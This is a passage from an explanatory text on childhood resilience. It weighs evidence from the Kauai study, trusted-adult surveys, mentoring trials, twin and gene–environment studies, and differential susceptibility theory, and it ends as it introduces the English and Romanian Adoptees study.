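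Adults can also give children opportunities. Werner called some of the supportive adults on Kauai "gatekeepers for the future". A teacher can recommend a pupil for a course, and an employer can take a chance on a school-leaver. In Germany, where schools sort children into academic and other tracks, Falk, Kosse and Pinger (2025) found that children from poorer families were 20 per cent more likely to enter a high-track programme if they had been randomly assigned a mentor for a year.

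Werner also noticed that children with a mentally ill parent could get away from conflict at home by spending time with adults elsewhere, and that a grandparent or older sibling could keep daily life going when the parent went into hospital.

These explanations apply to different kinds of adult. An adult has to be present to calm a frightened child, so this is usually someone who lives in the home or close by. A teacher who sees a pupil for one year can still change which school or job the pupil goes to next.

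### What the Kauai claim leaves out

Werner's statement covers the 72 resilient children. Her article gives no matching figure for the 129 high-risk children who developed serious problems, and without one nobody can tell how much difference an accepting adult made. If a share *p* of the 129 also had such an adult, the proportion of children with one who did well is

72 / (72 + 129 × *p*)

The table works this out for three invented values of *p*:

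| Share of the 129 with such an adult | All high-risk children with one | Share of these who did well |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 98 | 73% |
| 60% | 149 | 48% |
| 95% | 195 | 37% |

In the first case, an accepting adult is a strong sign that a child will do well. In the second, a child with an accepting adult is slightly more likely to struggle than to do well. In the third, having an accepting adult hardly helps predict how a child will do, since 36 per cent of all the high-risk children did well.

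In every row, no child without such an adult did well, so having one looks necessary. It was not sufficient in any row, because some children who had one still developed serious problems. Having one can also look necessary by chance. In the third row, only six children lack an accepting adult, and if the adult made no difference, there would still be about a 7 per cent chance that all six would be among those who struggled.

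Unconditional acceptance is also hard to judge from outside. A researcher who searches eighteen years of a successful child's life for one person who seems to have offered it will often find a grandmother or a teacher, but the same search might find someone for many of the children who struggled.

### What adults remember about support

Bellis, Hardcastle and colleagues (2017), in *Does continuous trusted adult support in childhood impart life-course resilience*, interviewed 7,047 adults in Wales and three areas of England. They asked whether, before the age of 18, people had had an adult they could trust and talk to about personal problems, and compared those who said they always had with everyone else.

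Among people with four or more adverse childhood experiences (ACEs) living in the most deprived fifth of neighbourhoods, an estimated 24 per cent of those who had always had a trusted adult had low mental well-being, compared with 44 per cent of the others. Low well-being meant a score more than one standard deviation below the average. An estimated 7 per cent of those who had always had a trusted adult had at least two of three unhealthy habits (daily smoking, weekly heavy drinking and a very poor diet), compared with 22 per cent of the others. Smoking rates differed much less, at 42 and 48 per cent.

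Based on Bellis and colleagues' odds ratios, support appears to have been promotive for well-being and protective, in the strict sense, against unhealthy habits. Among people with no ACEs, the odds of low well-being were 2.44 times as high without constant support as with it. Among those with four or more, they were a similar 2.54 times as high (8.32 / 3.27). For unhealthy habits, the ratio was only 1.15 among people with no ACEs, but 3.58 (6.16 / 1.72) among those with four or more.

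The survey does not fit well with the claim about "every child". Even in the most deprived areas, 56 per cent of people who had four or more ACEs and had not always had a trusted adult avoided low well-being. Some of them probably had an adult they could trust some of the time, and avoiding low well-being is a modest standard, but many people still seem to manage without constant support.

A supportive adult may be an ordinary resource for children in general, as Masten argues, but constant support was least common among the people who most needed it. About half of those with no ACEs remembered always having a trusted adult, compared with 23 per cent of those with four or more.

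Bethell, Jones and colleagues (2019), in *Positive Childhood Experiences and Adult Mental and Relational Health in a Statewide Sample*, asked Wisconsin adults about a wider set of supports. They counted seven positive childhood experiences:

- being able to talk to family about feelings
- having a family who stood by them in difficult times
- enjoying community traditions
- feeling they belonged in high school
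- feeling supported by friends
- having at least two adults other than their parents who took a genuine interest in them
- feeling safe and protected by an adult at home

The table shows the share who had ever received a diagnosis of depression or whose mental health had been poor on at least 14 of the past 30 days:

| Positive experiences | No ACEs | 1 ACE | 2–3 ACEs | 4 or more ACEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
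| 0–2 | 12% | 46% | 53% | 60% |
| 3–5 | 16% | 24% | 31% | 37% |
| 6–7 | 11% | 13% | 16% | 21% |

Among people with any adversity, those with the most positive experiences had roughly a third as much depression or poor mental health as those with the fewest. Among people without adversity, there was no clear difference. This pattern would make positive experiences protective in the strict sense. But only 106 people had no adversity and two or fewer positive experiences, and after testing for interactions, Bethell and colleagues chose to treat the adversity and positive-experience scores as independent.

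The full score was more strongly related to mental health than any single item. This suggests several sources of support together matter more than one adult, although a longer questionnaire is usually more reliable than a single question. Sege, Swedo and colleagues (2024), in *Prevalence of Positive Childhood Experiences Among Adults*, found that 53 per cent of adults in four American states reported six or seven positive childhood experiences, and 12 per cent reported two or fewer. People with more income and education reported more of them.

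### Faulty memories and likeable children

Both surveys asked people about their childhood and their present health in the same interview. Someone who is depressed at 45 may find it harder to remember an aunt's kindness, which would make support look more protective than it was. Bethell and colleagues cite studies that found no such bias in reports of adversity, but they could not check for it in reports of positive experiences. In Dunedin, recalled adversity predicted mental health problems somewhat better than childhood records did, and recalled support could similarly overstate the link with mental health. The order of events is also uncertain, because some Wisconsin respondents may have first become depressed at school, and depression can make a teenager feel friendless.

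Prospective studies follow children as they grow up, so they don't have to rely on adults' memories of childhood. One such study, on Kauai, found that how well a high-risk boy did as an adult could be predicted partly from the number of adults outside the household he liked to spend time with and from whether he later had a teacher as a mentor.

But children partly create their own support, as the sociable babies and good pupils on Kauai did. The same qualities could lead to success by other routes. Suppose that sociability has a correlation of 0.5 with support in childhood and 0.5 with success in adulthood, and that support itself does nothing. Support and success will still have a correlation of

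0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

which is large enough for a researcher to mistake for an effect of support.

Kraft, Bolves and Hurd (2023), in *How Informal Mentoring by Teachers, Counselors, and Coaches Supports Students' Long-Run Academic Success*, studied natural mentors, adults whom young people meet in ordinary life rather than through a programme. They compared the same students before and after they found a mentor at school, and they compared pairs of twins, best friends and romantic partners in which only one had a mentor. By their conservative estimate, having a mentor raised college attendance by 9.4 percentage points, and by more for poorer students.

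Comparing twins removes the influence of the home they share, and comparing friends removes some differences in interests and background. But the more ambitious twin may be the one who stays after class to talk to a teacher, so part of the 9.4 points could reflect ambition. Students in smaller classes, and in schools where pupils felt they belonged, were more likely to find a mentor, so schools can probably affect who gets one.

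### Trials of assigned mentors

In a randomised trial, chance decides who is offered a mentor, so a child's charm and ambition don't affect the choice. Meta-analyses of formal mentoring programmes find an average effect size of about 0.2 on young people's behaviour and emotions, according to *The effectiveness of Chance UK's mentoring programme in improving behavioural and emotional outcomes*, a plan for a British trial. This means the average young person in a mentoring group does better than about 58 per cent of those in a comparison group. Some of the studies in such meta-analyses are not randomised, so the true average could be lower.

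The best evidence comes from Big Brothers Big Sisters, the largest mentoring organisation in the United States. It pairs children, mostly from poor families and often living with one parent, with adult volunteers whom its staff have interviewed and checked. Each pair meets a few times a month for at least a year to play sport, see a film or have a meal. The volunteers act as friends rather than tutors.

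The first large trial began in 1991 and included 1,138 young people aged 10 to 16. Half could have a mentor straight away, and the other half had to wait 18 months. Arnold Ventures' *Evidence Summary for Big Brothers Big Sisters Community-Based Mentoring* (2026) reports that 6 per cent of the first group started using illegal drugs during that time, compared with 12 per cent of the second, and that the first group hit people about a third less often. The researchers tested 48 outcomes and found eight statistically significant benefits. If mentoring did nothing, about 48 × 0.05 = 2.4 results would reach significance by chance, whether as benefits or harms. Some of the eight are therefore probably real, but it is impossible to tell which. *Developing a typology of mentoring programmes for young people attending secondary school* notes that this trial found no effect on self-worth or self-confidence,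 which counts against the idea that mentors help mainly by raising self-esteem.

In *The Long-Term Impacts of Mentors*, Bell and Petkova (2023) later traced the participants in American tax records. By their early thirties, 61 per cent of those offered a mentor had enrolled in college, compared with 51 per cent of those who had to wait for one, an effect size of about 0.25. They detected no difference in earnings, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a gain of up to 18 per cent.

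Bell and Petkova then looked at a larger set of records from the organisation's Boston agency, where applicants who got a mentor earned 19 per cent more between ages 20 and 25 than those who never did. Mentors in Boston were not assigned at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Big Brothers Big Sisters of America's *First-of-its-kind study reveals mentorship as a cost-effective solution to drive socioeconomic mobility* (2025) says that higher earnings and the tax on them would repay the government's costs within seven years. That calculation depends on an earnings gain that the randomised comparison did not detect.

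The second trial enrolled young people between 2018 and 2020. DuBois, Herrera and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of the Effects of the Big Brothers Big Sisters*, offered a mentor to 1,011 of them and asked another 342 to wait four years. The young people were about 12 when they joined. The table gives some results after four years:

| Outcome | Offered a mentor | Asked to wait | Effect size |
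|---|---|---|---|
| Violent behaviour in past 2.5 years | 29.6% | 43.0% | 0.35 |
| Repeated alcohol or drug use in past 6 months | 18.2% | 31.4% | 0.44 |
| Theft or damage to property in past 2.5 years | 26.4% | 34.1% | 0.23 |
| Thoughts of suicide | 16.6% | 28.4% | 0.42 |
| Arrest in past 4 years | 9.4% | 13.4% | 0.21 (not significant) |

The property result was no longer significant after a correction for testing several main outcomes. The group that was offered mentors also had fewer depressive symptoms (0.24), more hope for the future (0.33) and higher self-esteem (0.18).

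These are large effects for a programme that costs a few thousand dollars per child, but there are reasons for caution. Apart from arrests, they rely on reports from young people and their parents, some of whom may have answered favourably out of gratitude. For violence and property offences, the researchers had answers for 75 per cent of the mentoring group and 84 per cent of the waiting group. If families with a troubled teenager were more likely to drop out of the mentoring group, the programme would look better than it was. Arnold Ventures, which helped fund this trial, calls the evidence from the two trials "highly promising but not definitive". DuBois and Herrera sit on the organisation's research advisory committee and have worked for it as paid consultants.

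Neither trial directly tests whether a child needs one caring adult. When the second trial began, about 60 per cent of the young people in each group already had a very important adult in their lives other than a parent, so for most of those given a mentor, the mentor was an extra adult. The 60 per cent figure also makes the second row of the Kauai table fairly plausible, since a majority of disadvantaged children can have such an adult. However, American families who apply for a mentor may differ a good deal from high-risk families on Kauai.

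### Why an assigned mentor may do less

Assigned mentors appear to help less than natural ones partly because the published effects are averages over everyone offered a mentor, including those who never got one. In the second trial, only 68 per cent of those offered a mentor ever got one, because agencies often cannot find a suitable volunteer, especially for boys. In the first trial, 78 per cent had a mentor within 18 months. If the offer did nothing for the rest, and nobody in the waiting group ever got a mentor, the average gain of 10 percentage points in college enrolment means a gain of about 13 points (10 / 0.78) for those who were matched.

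Mentors also spend little time with the child. Bell and Petkova estimate that a typical pair in the first trial spent a total of roughly 220 hours together, about 3 per cent of the time an average parent spends with a child. A foster family can take over a child's whole upbringing, and a grandmother next door may be there most evenings. A mentor who comes on Saturdays will seldom be present when a parent comes home drunk on a weeknight, so the Council's account of an adult calming a child's stress response fits mentors less well than it fits relatives.

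Assigned relationships also tend to end. In the second trial, a young person's first match lasted 22.5 months on average, and after four years only a fifth of those offered a mentor said they still had one. By then, the group offered mentors was only slightly more likely than the waiting group to have an adult outside the family to talk to about the future, and the difference could be due to chance. If mentors did reduce violence and drug use as much as reported, the benefit must have outlasted many of the relationships. Bell and Petkova add that an unsuccessful match might harm a child by making them less willing to trust adults.

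Agency staff pair children and volunteers by sex, location and shared interests, but they cannot guarantee that the two will like each other. A child and a natural mentor, such as a coach or an aunt, have already chosen to spend time together, and the adult often knows the family. That choice also makes natural mentors look better in observational studies, because adults may choose children who were going to do well anyway. College attendance is the only outcome with a good estimate for both kinds of mentor, and there is no sign that natural mentors improve it more. The estimated gain is 9.4 percentage points for having a natural mentor at school and 10 points for merely being offered an assigned one. These figures come from different groups of young people, and neither is precise enough to show which kind of mentor helps more.

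What mentors do may matter, as well as how they meet the child. County Health Rankings' *Mentoring programs to prevent youth delinquency* reports that programmes focused on emotional support or speaking up for the young person appear to achieve more than those focused on teaching or setting an example. Some programmes now try to combine the trust of a natural bond with professional help. In youth-initiated mentoring, a professional helps a young person choose a mentor from the adults they already know. Boering, Groenman and colleagues (2024) set out to evaluate this approach in the Netherlands in *Effectiveness, working mechanisms, and implementation of youth-initiated mentoring for juvenile delinquents*, and found little experimental research on whether it prevents delinquency. A child who knows no trustworthy adult would still need someone to provide one.

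## Inherited differences in temperament and sensitivity

The average gains in the mentoring trials can combine large gains for some children with none for others. Siblings raised in the same troubled home also often turn out differently. Inherited differences may explain part of this variation.

Genes could make a child resilient in three ways. They could affect the outcome directly, as when a child inherits an even temper and seldom gets into fights, regardless of who is looking after them. They could affect the care a child receives, because adults enjoy looking after a cheerful baby, and a curious teenager may seek out a helpful teacher. They could also affect how strongly a child reacts to the way others treat them, so that the same neglect badly harms one child and barely affects another.

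### Resilience in 1,116 pairs of twins

Kim-Cohen, Moffitt and colleagues (2004), in *Genetic and environmental processes in young children's resilience and vulnerability*, studied 1,116 pairs of five-year-old twins in the British E-Risk cohort. They measured resilience with residuals, counting children as resilient if they scored better than their family's deprivation predicted. According to UW–Madison's *Study shows that genes can protect kids against poverty* (2004), deprivation included more than low income. Many parents had little education, no car and a menial job or none, and their homes were often overcrowded, damp or in disrepair.

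Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Both kinds usually grow up in one home, so if identical twins are more alike than fraternal twins, genes are the likely reason. A simple calculation uses the correlation between twins, r, to divide the differences between children into three parts:

- genes = 2 × (r for identical twins − r for fraternal twins)
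- shared environment = (2 × r for fraternal twins) − r for identical twins
- non-shared environment = 1 − r for identical twins

Shared environment means the non-genetic influences that make children in the same home alike. Non-shared environment means the non-genetic influences that make them different, such as an illness or a friend that only one twin has, and it also includes measurement error. The calculation assumes that parents and others do not treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins in ways that affect the outcome.

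Genes accounted for 70 per cent of the differences in behavioural resilience, meaning less antisocial behaviour than a family's deprivation predicted, and 46 per cent of the differences in cognitive resilience. These percentages describe how children in this group differed from one another and cannot show how much of any one child's good behaviour came from genes.

The percentages also depend on how the researchers defined resilience. If they subtract the predicted effect of poverty from children's behaviour, they remove differences that would otherwise count as shared environment, because both twins in a pair live in the same poverty. Suppose the variance in behaviour is 100, of which 60 comes from genes, 25 from shared environment and 15 from everything else. If poverty explains 10 of the 25, subtracting its effect leaves a total of 90, and the genetic share rises from 60 to 67 per cent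 (60/90), even though the effects of genes and poverty on behaviour have not changed.

Vazquez, Shewark and colleagues (2021) raise another objection in *The etiology of resilience to disadvantage*. A residual also covers well-off children who do worse than predicted, so the 70 per cent partly reflects vulnerability among children who faced little adversity.

The heritability of resilience also differs between ages and outcomes, so there is no single figure for it. Amstadter, Myers and Kendler (2014) measured resilience in 7,500 adult twins by comparing their symptoms of anxiety and depression with those predicted from the stressful events they had been through. Genes accounted for about 31 per cent of the differences in resilience at each of two assessments, and more after the researchers allowed for measurement error.

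### Care that children help to create

Kim-Cohen and colleagues also found that deprived children tended to do better than predicted if they had a warm mother, stimulating activities or an outgoing temperament. According to UW–Madison, twins who did more with a parent generally scored higher on intelligence tests than twins from similar backgrounds who did less. Many of these activities, such as a long walk or a trip to the park, cost little or nothing.

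Warmth and walks may not be what made these children resilient, because children's genes and surroundings are related. Behaviour geneticists call this gene–environment correlation. Calm parents may pass on a calm temperament as well as provide a calm home. A child's own temperament can draw out warmth or irritation from others, as it seems to have done among the infants on Kauai. Older children also choose friends, clubs and hobbies that suit them.

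Kim-Cohen and colleagues concluded that the protective processes worked through both genes and the environment. A more direct way to separate the two is to compare identical twins and check whether the one who gets more warmth also does better. Some of the maltreatment studies used a similar comparison for abuse.

Bezek, Shewark and colleagues (2025), in *A person‐centered and genetically informed approach toward characterizing multidomain resilience*, studied 708 twins, mostly teenagers, from disadvantaged neighbourhoods in Michigan. They used ten measures of mental health, social life and schoolwork, with reports from the twins, parents and teachers. About 63 per cent were doing well in all three areas, 19 per cent had a good social life but poorer mental health, and 18 per cent were doing badly throughout. Within identical pairs, the twin who had a more nurturing and less conflicted relationship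 with the parent tended to be more resilient.

This is good evidence that the link between parenting and resilience is not entirely genetic. It is weaker evidence that parenting causes resilience, because a child's difficulties may affect the parenting instead. Even if two twins have the same genes, one may become depressed after being bullied and start more arguments at home.

### What siblings share at home

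Twin and adoption studies have repeatedly found that shared environment explains little of why adults differ in personality. Adoption gives the most direct test, since two unrelated children adopted into the same family share a home but not their genes. As adults, they are barely more alike in personality than strangers. Shared environment usually explains more of the differences in children's behaviour and schooling. Some readers have taken the adult findings to mean that parents hardly matter.

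That conclusion goes too far, partly because these studies include few very bad homes. Adoption agencies screen parents, and families in chaos seldom volunteer for research. Suppose that in the whole population the variance in some outcome is 100, of which 30 comes from the quality of the home. Shared environment then accounts for 30 per cent. If a study covers only half the usual spread of homes, as measured by the standard deviation, the variance due to the home falls to a quarter:

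30 / 4 = 7.5, and 7.5 / (70 + 7.5) = 10 per cent

A better home helps each child in the study exactly as much as before, but shared environment now appears to matter only a third as much.

Even a study that included every home could give a small figure for something devastating. If one home in 100 lowers its children's outcomes by two standard deviations, those homes add only

0.01 × 0.99 × 2² = 0.04

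to a variance of 1, or about 4 per cent of the total. Shared environment measures how much homes contribute to the differences across a population. It doesn't measure how much damage the worst home does to the child who lives there.

The usual twin calculation can also count the effects of a home as genetic. If a harsh home badly harms children with a certain inherited temperament but has little effect on others, identical twins will both react badly or both cope, while fraternal twins may differ. The calculation will attribute the identical twins' greater similarity entirely to genes, even though the harmed children would have been fine in a kinder home. High heritability therefore does not show how much children depend on good care.

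Vazquez and colleagues avoided part of the problem by studying only disadvantaged children. Their 417 pairs, aged 6 to 11, lived in Michigan and met at least two of three conditions: a family income of $55,000 or less, a poor neighbourhood, and exposure to community violence. Mothers described the children's friendships, activities, schoolwork and mental health.

| Area | r, identical twins | r, fraternal twins | Genes | Shared environment | Non-shared environment |
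|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social life | 0.84 | 0.73 | 22% | 61% | 17% |
| Mental health | 0.62 | 0.50 | 40% | 28% | 32% |
| Schoolwork | 0.70 | 0.21 | 65% | 0% | 35% |

For social life, the simple formula gives almost the same answer as the researchers' model: 22 per cent for genes, 62 for shared environment and 16 for the rest. The 61 per cent estimate for shared environment counts against the view that the family home has little influence, but it is probably too high. The social scale covers clubs and friends, and parents often sign both twins up for the same club. The same mother also rated both twins, so a tendency to see the best in her children would make them look more alike.

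When the researchers combined the three areas into one measure of general resilience, they estimated that shared environment accounted for 15 per cent of the variation, but the estimate was not statistically significant. They calculated from a simulation that the study had only a 9 per cent chance of detecting an effect of that size, so the result can't show that the home made no difference.

### Orchids and dandelions

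Psychiatrists have traditionally used the diathesis-stress model to explain why some children react worse than others to adversity. A diathesis is a built-in weakness, such as an inherited tendency to depression, that causes trouble only when life becomes stressful. On this view, sensitivity can only harm a child, or at best make no difference if the child's life is easy enough.

Boyce and Ellis (2005) questioned this account in *Biological sensitivity to context*. They argued that children whose hearts and stress hormones react much more strongly than others' to a challenge are more sensitive to their surroundings in general, including good ones. Researchers had generally regarded these strong reactions as a harmful leftover from evolution. University of Utah's *Biological Sensitivity to Context/Adaptive Calibration Model*, a page about Ellis's research, uses "orchid children" for those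 who respond strongly to both highly stressful and highly nurturing surroundings, and "dandelion children" for less reactive children, who function adequately in a wide range of conditions.

Boyce and Ellis proposed that early experience, as well as inheritance, shapes children's sensitivity, and that both very stressful and very protective surroundings make children more reactive. Greater reactivity can help a child in danger notice threats and a child in a supportive home take in more of the support. In a companion paper, *Biological sensitivity to context*, Ellis, Essex and Boyce looked for this pattern in two studies with 249 children. The analyses were exploratory and used existing data, so they could suggest the pattern but not confirm it.

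The psychologist Jay Belsky reached a similar idea by thinking about evolution. Parents cannot know what world their children will face. If every child adapts closely to its upbringing and the world then changes, all of them may be badly prepared. A family reduces this risk if its children differ in how much upbringing shapes them. Belsky and Pluess (2009), in *Beyond diathesis stress*, reviewed evidence that the people most vulnerable to adversity also benefit most from support, or from the absence of adversity. They called this differential susceptibility. Ellis, Boyce, Belsky and colleagues (2011) later brought the two theories together, since both predict that some people are more open than others to both good and bad influences.

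### Where the lines cross

Both theories predict an interaction between the child and the surroundings, so the same equation can describe either of them:

outcome = b0 + b1E + b2S + b3ES

E is the quality of the surroundings, from bad to good, and S is the child's sensitivity. In the simplest case, S is 0 for a hardy child and 1 for a sensitive one. The hardy child's outcome is then b0 + b1E, and the sensitive child's is (b0 + b2) + (b1 + b3)E. The two are equal when b2 + b3E = 0, so the lines cross at

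E = −b2 / b3

*Distinguishing Ordinal and Disordinal Interactions* (Widaman, Helm and colleagues, 2012) points out that differential susceptibility and diathesis-stress can predict identical slopes when children's outcomes are plotted against the quality of their homes. The two models differ in where the lines for sensitive and hardy children cross. Under differential susceptibility, they cross somewhere in the middle of the range, so sensitive children do worse than hardy ones in bad homes and better in good homes. Under diathesis-stress, the lines meet only at the good end of the range or beyond it.

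In this example, E measures the quality of the home from −2 (very bad) to 2 (very good), and the hardy child's outcome is 50 + 2E. Under differential susceptibility, a sensitive child's outcome might be 50 + 10E. Then b2 is 0, b3 is 8, and the lines cross at 0, an average home. Under diathesis-stress, with the same slopes, the sensitive child's outcome might be 34 + 10E. Then b2 is −16, b3 is still 8, and the lines meet at 16/8 = 2, a very good home.

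| Home | Hardy child | Sensitive child, differential susceptibility | Sensitive child, diathesis-stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very bad (−2) | 46 | 30 | 14 |
| Average (0) | 50 | 50 | 34 |
| Very good (2) | 54 | 70 | 54 |

Diathesis-stress and differential susceptibility theories both predict that sensitive children will fall behind others in a study limited to homes that are average or worse. Differential susceptibility also predicts that sensitive children will do better than others in better-than-average homes, but resilience studies often include few of those. Some children whom researchers have described as vulnerable may therefore have an advantage in good homes that the studies could not detect.

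A third possibility is vantage sensitivity, in which sensitive children gain more than others from good surroundings but lose no more from bad ones. The lines would then meet at −2 if each kept the same slope.

### Why a crossing is hard to detect

Establishing where the lines for sensitive and hardy children cross requires a very large sample. Roisman, Newman and colleagues (2012), in *Distinguishing differential susceptibility from diathesis–stress*, recommended stricter tests than looking at a graph. One test requires a statistically significant difference between the two groups at both ends of the range. Another calculates what share of the area between the two lines lies on the good side of the crossing. In the differential susceptibility example, the two triangles each have an area of 16, so the share is 0.5. Under diathesis-stress it is 0. Roisman and colleagues suggested that a share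 between 0.4 and 0.6 fits differential susceptibility well.

Del Giudice (2017), in *Statistical Tests of Differential Susceptibility*, ran these tests on six million simulated samples. For an interaction that explained 1 per cent of the variance, a realistic size, researchers needed about 600 people for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, and about 900 for the same chance of finding a significant difference at both ends. Adding the 0.4-to-0.6 rule raised the number to about 3,100, even when the lines crossed exactly in the middle. Most published studies had between 200 and 700 people.

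The rule also excludes patterns that closely resemble differential susceptibility. If the lines in the example crossed at 0.5 instead of 0, sensitive children would still do better in good homes, but only 26 per cent of the area would lie on that side. Del Giudice proposed accepting any share from 20 to 80 per cent.

An interaction that explains 1 per cent of the variance is far weaker than the orchid image suggests. If outcomes have a standard deviation of 10 and half the children are sensitive, the two groups' slopes differ by 2 points rather than 8. For example, hardy children might score 50 + 2E and sensitive children 50 + 4E, where E is the quality of the home in standard deviations from the average. In a home two standard deviations worse than average, they would score 46 and 42. That difference matters, but it is much smaller than the gap between 46 and 30 that a slope difference of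 8 would produce.

Results from real children are mixed. Widaman and colleagues analysed the social skills of 438 participants in a large American study of early child care and found a crossing near the average environment, as differential susceptibility predicts. Del Giudice reports that meta-analyses have found reliable evidence in some areas, but that individual studies often disagree. Small samples would produce disagreement even if the theory were right, and they make it easier to mistake a chance result for a real effect.

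### Sorting people by sensitivity

Some researchers measure sensitivity with a questionnaire that asks, for example, how easily loud noises overwhelm a person. In *Dandelions, tulips and orchids*, Lionetti, Aron and colleagues (2018) gave one to 906 adults and used a statistical model to look for groups. They found three rather than two: 31 per cent were highly sensitive, 29 per cent had low sensitivity, and the 40 per cent in the middle were named tulips.

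The number of groups has been more consistent across studies than their sizes. *Environmental sensitivity in young adolescents* also found three groups in Poland, but the middle group was smaller and the low-sensitivity group larger than in some earlier research. It cites one study that put 14 per cent of young people in the low group and another that put 25 to 35 per cent there. As with Bonanno's resilient trajectories, a model can divide a continuous scale into groups even if no distinct types exist.

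These surveys also show only that people differ in how they describe themselves. A person can find noise unbearable without having been unusually affected by a parent's warmth or cruelty. To test whether people who report more sensitivity are more affected by their upbringing, researchers also need to measure upbringing and outcomes.

### The search for sensitivity genes

For about a decade, many researchers thought they had found the genes responsible for these differences. Kim-Cohen and Gold describe the two famous results in *Measured Gene–Environment Interactions and Mechanisms Promoting Resilient Development* (2009). Avshalom Caspi and colleagues reported in 2002 that maltreatment led to more antisocial behaviour in people with a less active version of MAOA, a gene for an enzyme that breaks down serotonin and related brain chemicals. In 2003 they reported that stress and maltreatment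 led to more depression in people with a short version of the serotonin transporter gene. Neither gene seemed to make a difference to people who had not faced such adversity.

These findings seemed to fit the diathesis-stress model. Belsky, Jonassaint and colleagues (2009), in *Vulnerability genes or plasticity genes?*, argued that the supposed risk versions of genes might also make people more responsive to good experiences. A randomised trial by Bakermans-Kranenburg and colleagues, which coached parents to respond more sensitively to their toddlers, seemed to support this. The coaching reduced behaviour problems more in children with a version of a dopamine gene that researchers had linked to hyperactivity, but this was a result for one gene in one trial.

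Kim-Cohen and Gold wrote in 2009 that several independent studies had replicated both of Caspi's findings, though they acknowledged that the debate continued. But in 2018 Robert Culverhouse and a large group of collaborators pooled data on more than 38,000 people and found no strong interaction between the serotonin transporter gene and stress in causing depression.

One reason for the early successes is that common genetic variants have tiny effects, rarely explaining even 1 per cent of the differences in a trait. Suppose that researchers test 1,000 combinations of a gene and an experience, that 20 of them involve a real interaction, and that small samples give each real one a 20 per cent chance of reaching significance. The researchers will find 4 real interactions, but 5 per cent of the other 980 combinations will also reach significance by chance, adding 49 false ones. More than nine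 in ten of the apparent discoveries will therefore be wrong, and journals are more likely to publish significant results than null ones.

Researchers have turned to polygenic scores, which add up the small effects of many genetic variants. They can build one for sensitivity by studying identical twins, who differ mainly because of experiences they did not share and measurement error. If twins with a certain variant differ more from their co-twins than twins without it do, the variant may make people more sensitive to those experiences.

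Robert Keers and colleagues used this approach in 2016 with about a thousand pairs. Other children with high scores seemed more affected by how their parents treated them. Among children treated for anxiety, high scorers recovered more often with individual therapy than with less intensive kinds, while the kind of therapy made little difference for low scorers.

In *Genetics of monozygotic twins reveals the impact of environmental sensitivity*, Assary, Coleman and colleagues (2025) used the same approach with up to 10,896 twin pairs from 11 studies. They looked at seven traits, including depression, anxiety, autistic traits and well-being, and found 13 associations: two with single genetic variants, two with genes and nine with sets of related genes. Some made biological sense, such as a link between variation in psychotic-like experiences and genes that help regulate dopamine.

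Measured genetic variants accounted for between 0 and 18 per cent of the differences in sensitivity, depending on the trait and age group, and none of these estimates was statistically significant. The highest estimate, for attention and hyperactivity symptoms in adolescents, has a margin of error from zero to about 40 per cent. If a study of this size cannot measure the genetic contribution well, a score built from a thousand twin pairs must be very imprecise. The twins were also all of European ancestry.

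This approach has a more basic limitation for research on upbringing, because differences between twins reveal sensitivity only to experiences that one twin had and the other did not. If a violent father terrifies both twins equally and both become depressed, they will not differ, however sensitive they are. The approach therefore misses much of how a bad home affects children.

### One sensitivity or several

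A child might be deeply affected by a parent's moods and indifferent to what classmates think, while a brother is the opposite. Both would be orchids in one part of life and dandelions in another, whereas the orchid image suggests that the same children are sensitive to everything.

A twin study gives some reason to doubt that sensitivity is a single trait. *Individual Differences and Susceptibility to Burnout Syndrome* describes how a large group of adolescent twins completed a sensitivity questionnaire, which showed a heritability of 47 per cent. The genetic influences on sensitivity to good experiences differed from those on sensitivity to bad ones. If this is right, some people could inherit a strong reaction to harm without an equally strong response to kindness.

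Belsky reviewed observational studies and trials in which people considered vulnerable responded more than others to both good and bad conditions, and noted what remained unknown. He and his colleagues later tested whether the same children respond to different influences. They estimated how much each child contributed to the overall link between an experience, such as parenting, and an outcome, such as behaviour. They then checked whether the children who contributed most to one link also contributed most to others. The overlap was modest, which suggests that many children are sensitive to some influences but not others.

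Measurement error could also explain a modest overlap. An estimate of one child's sensitivity is very noisy, because nobody can observe how the same child would have turned out in a different home. If each estimate has a reliability of 0.3, meaning that only 30 per cent of the differences in it are real, two estimates of exactly the same sensitivity would have a correlation of only

√(0.3 × 0.3) = 0.3

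So the tests count against a single sensitivity that dominates a child's whole development, but they do not rule out a weaker general tendency.

### What each pattern implies for robustness

If a score of 45 counts as doing well in the differential susceptibility example, and half the children are sensitive, then every child in an average home does well and development looks robust. In very bad homes, the hardy children still pass with 46, while the sensitive ones fail with 30. The hardy children had no special support, and even a very good home would have raised their scores by only 8 points. A researcher would still find that half the children were resilient, and might look for the supports that had protected them. The sensitive children would have done as well as the hardy ones in an average home, and far better in a very good one.

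Sensitive children would fare worse under the diathesis-stress model, in which they would do as well as other children only in the best homes. Under the vantage sensitivity model, poor care would harm them no more than it harms less sensitive children, but they would miss a larger benefit from good care.

Genes can directly improve how well a child does without making the child less sensitive to poor care. For example, a child who inherits an even temper might score 10 points higher than a sibling in every home, yet lose as many points as the sibling when care gets worse. The 10-point advantage can still keep this child above the cutoff for doing well in a home where the sibling falls below it.

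Children who do well because they attract good care still need an adult who can give it. A charming child with a depressed mother may get that care from an aunt or a teacher. In an orphanage where one worker looks after twenty infants, charm may bring very little extra attention, and much of the inherited advantage could disappear.

Differences in sensitivity can also make average results misleading. If a programme improves every home equally, and the sensitive half of the children gain 10 points while the hardy half gain 2, the average gain is 6. That figure overstates the benefit to hardy children and understates it for sensitive ones. It would make sense to offer sensitive children the most help, but neither questionnaires nor genetic scores can yet reliably identify them individually. The hardy children's success is therefore a poor reason to withhold help from others in the same conditions.

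## Recovery after severe early deprivation

Most of the children described so far had someone who fed them, held them and talked to them, even if badly or only briefly. Many infants in Romanian state institutions under the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu had no such person. After the regime fell at the end of 1989, foreign families adopted some of these children, and a decade later researchers placed others in foster homes. Studying these children is the closest anyone can ethically come to learning how children develop without the care that almost every child receives.

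### The English and Romanian Adoptees study

Michael Rutter and his colleagues enrolled 165 children whom British families had adopted from Romania between 1990 and 1992. For comparison, they enrolled 52 children who had been adopted within Britain before the age of six months and had not been neglected or abused. *Child-to-adult neurodevelopmental and mental health trajectories after early life deprivation* (Sonuga-Barke, Kennedy and colleagues, 2017) reports how both groups were doing at ages 6, 11, 15 and 22 to 25.

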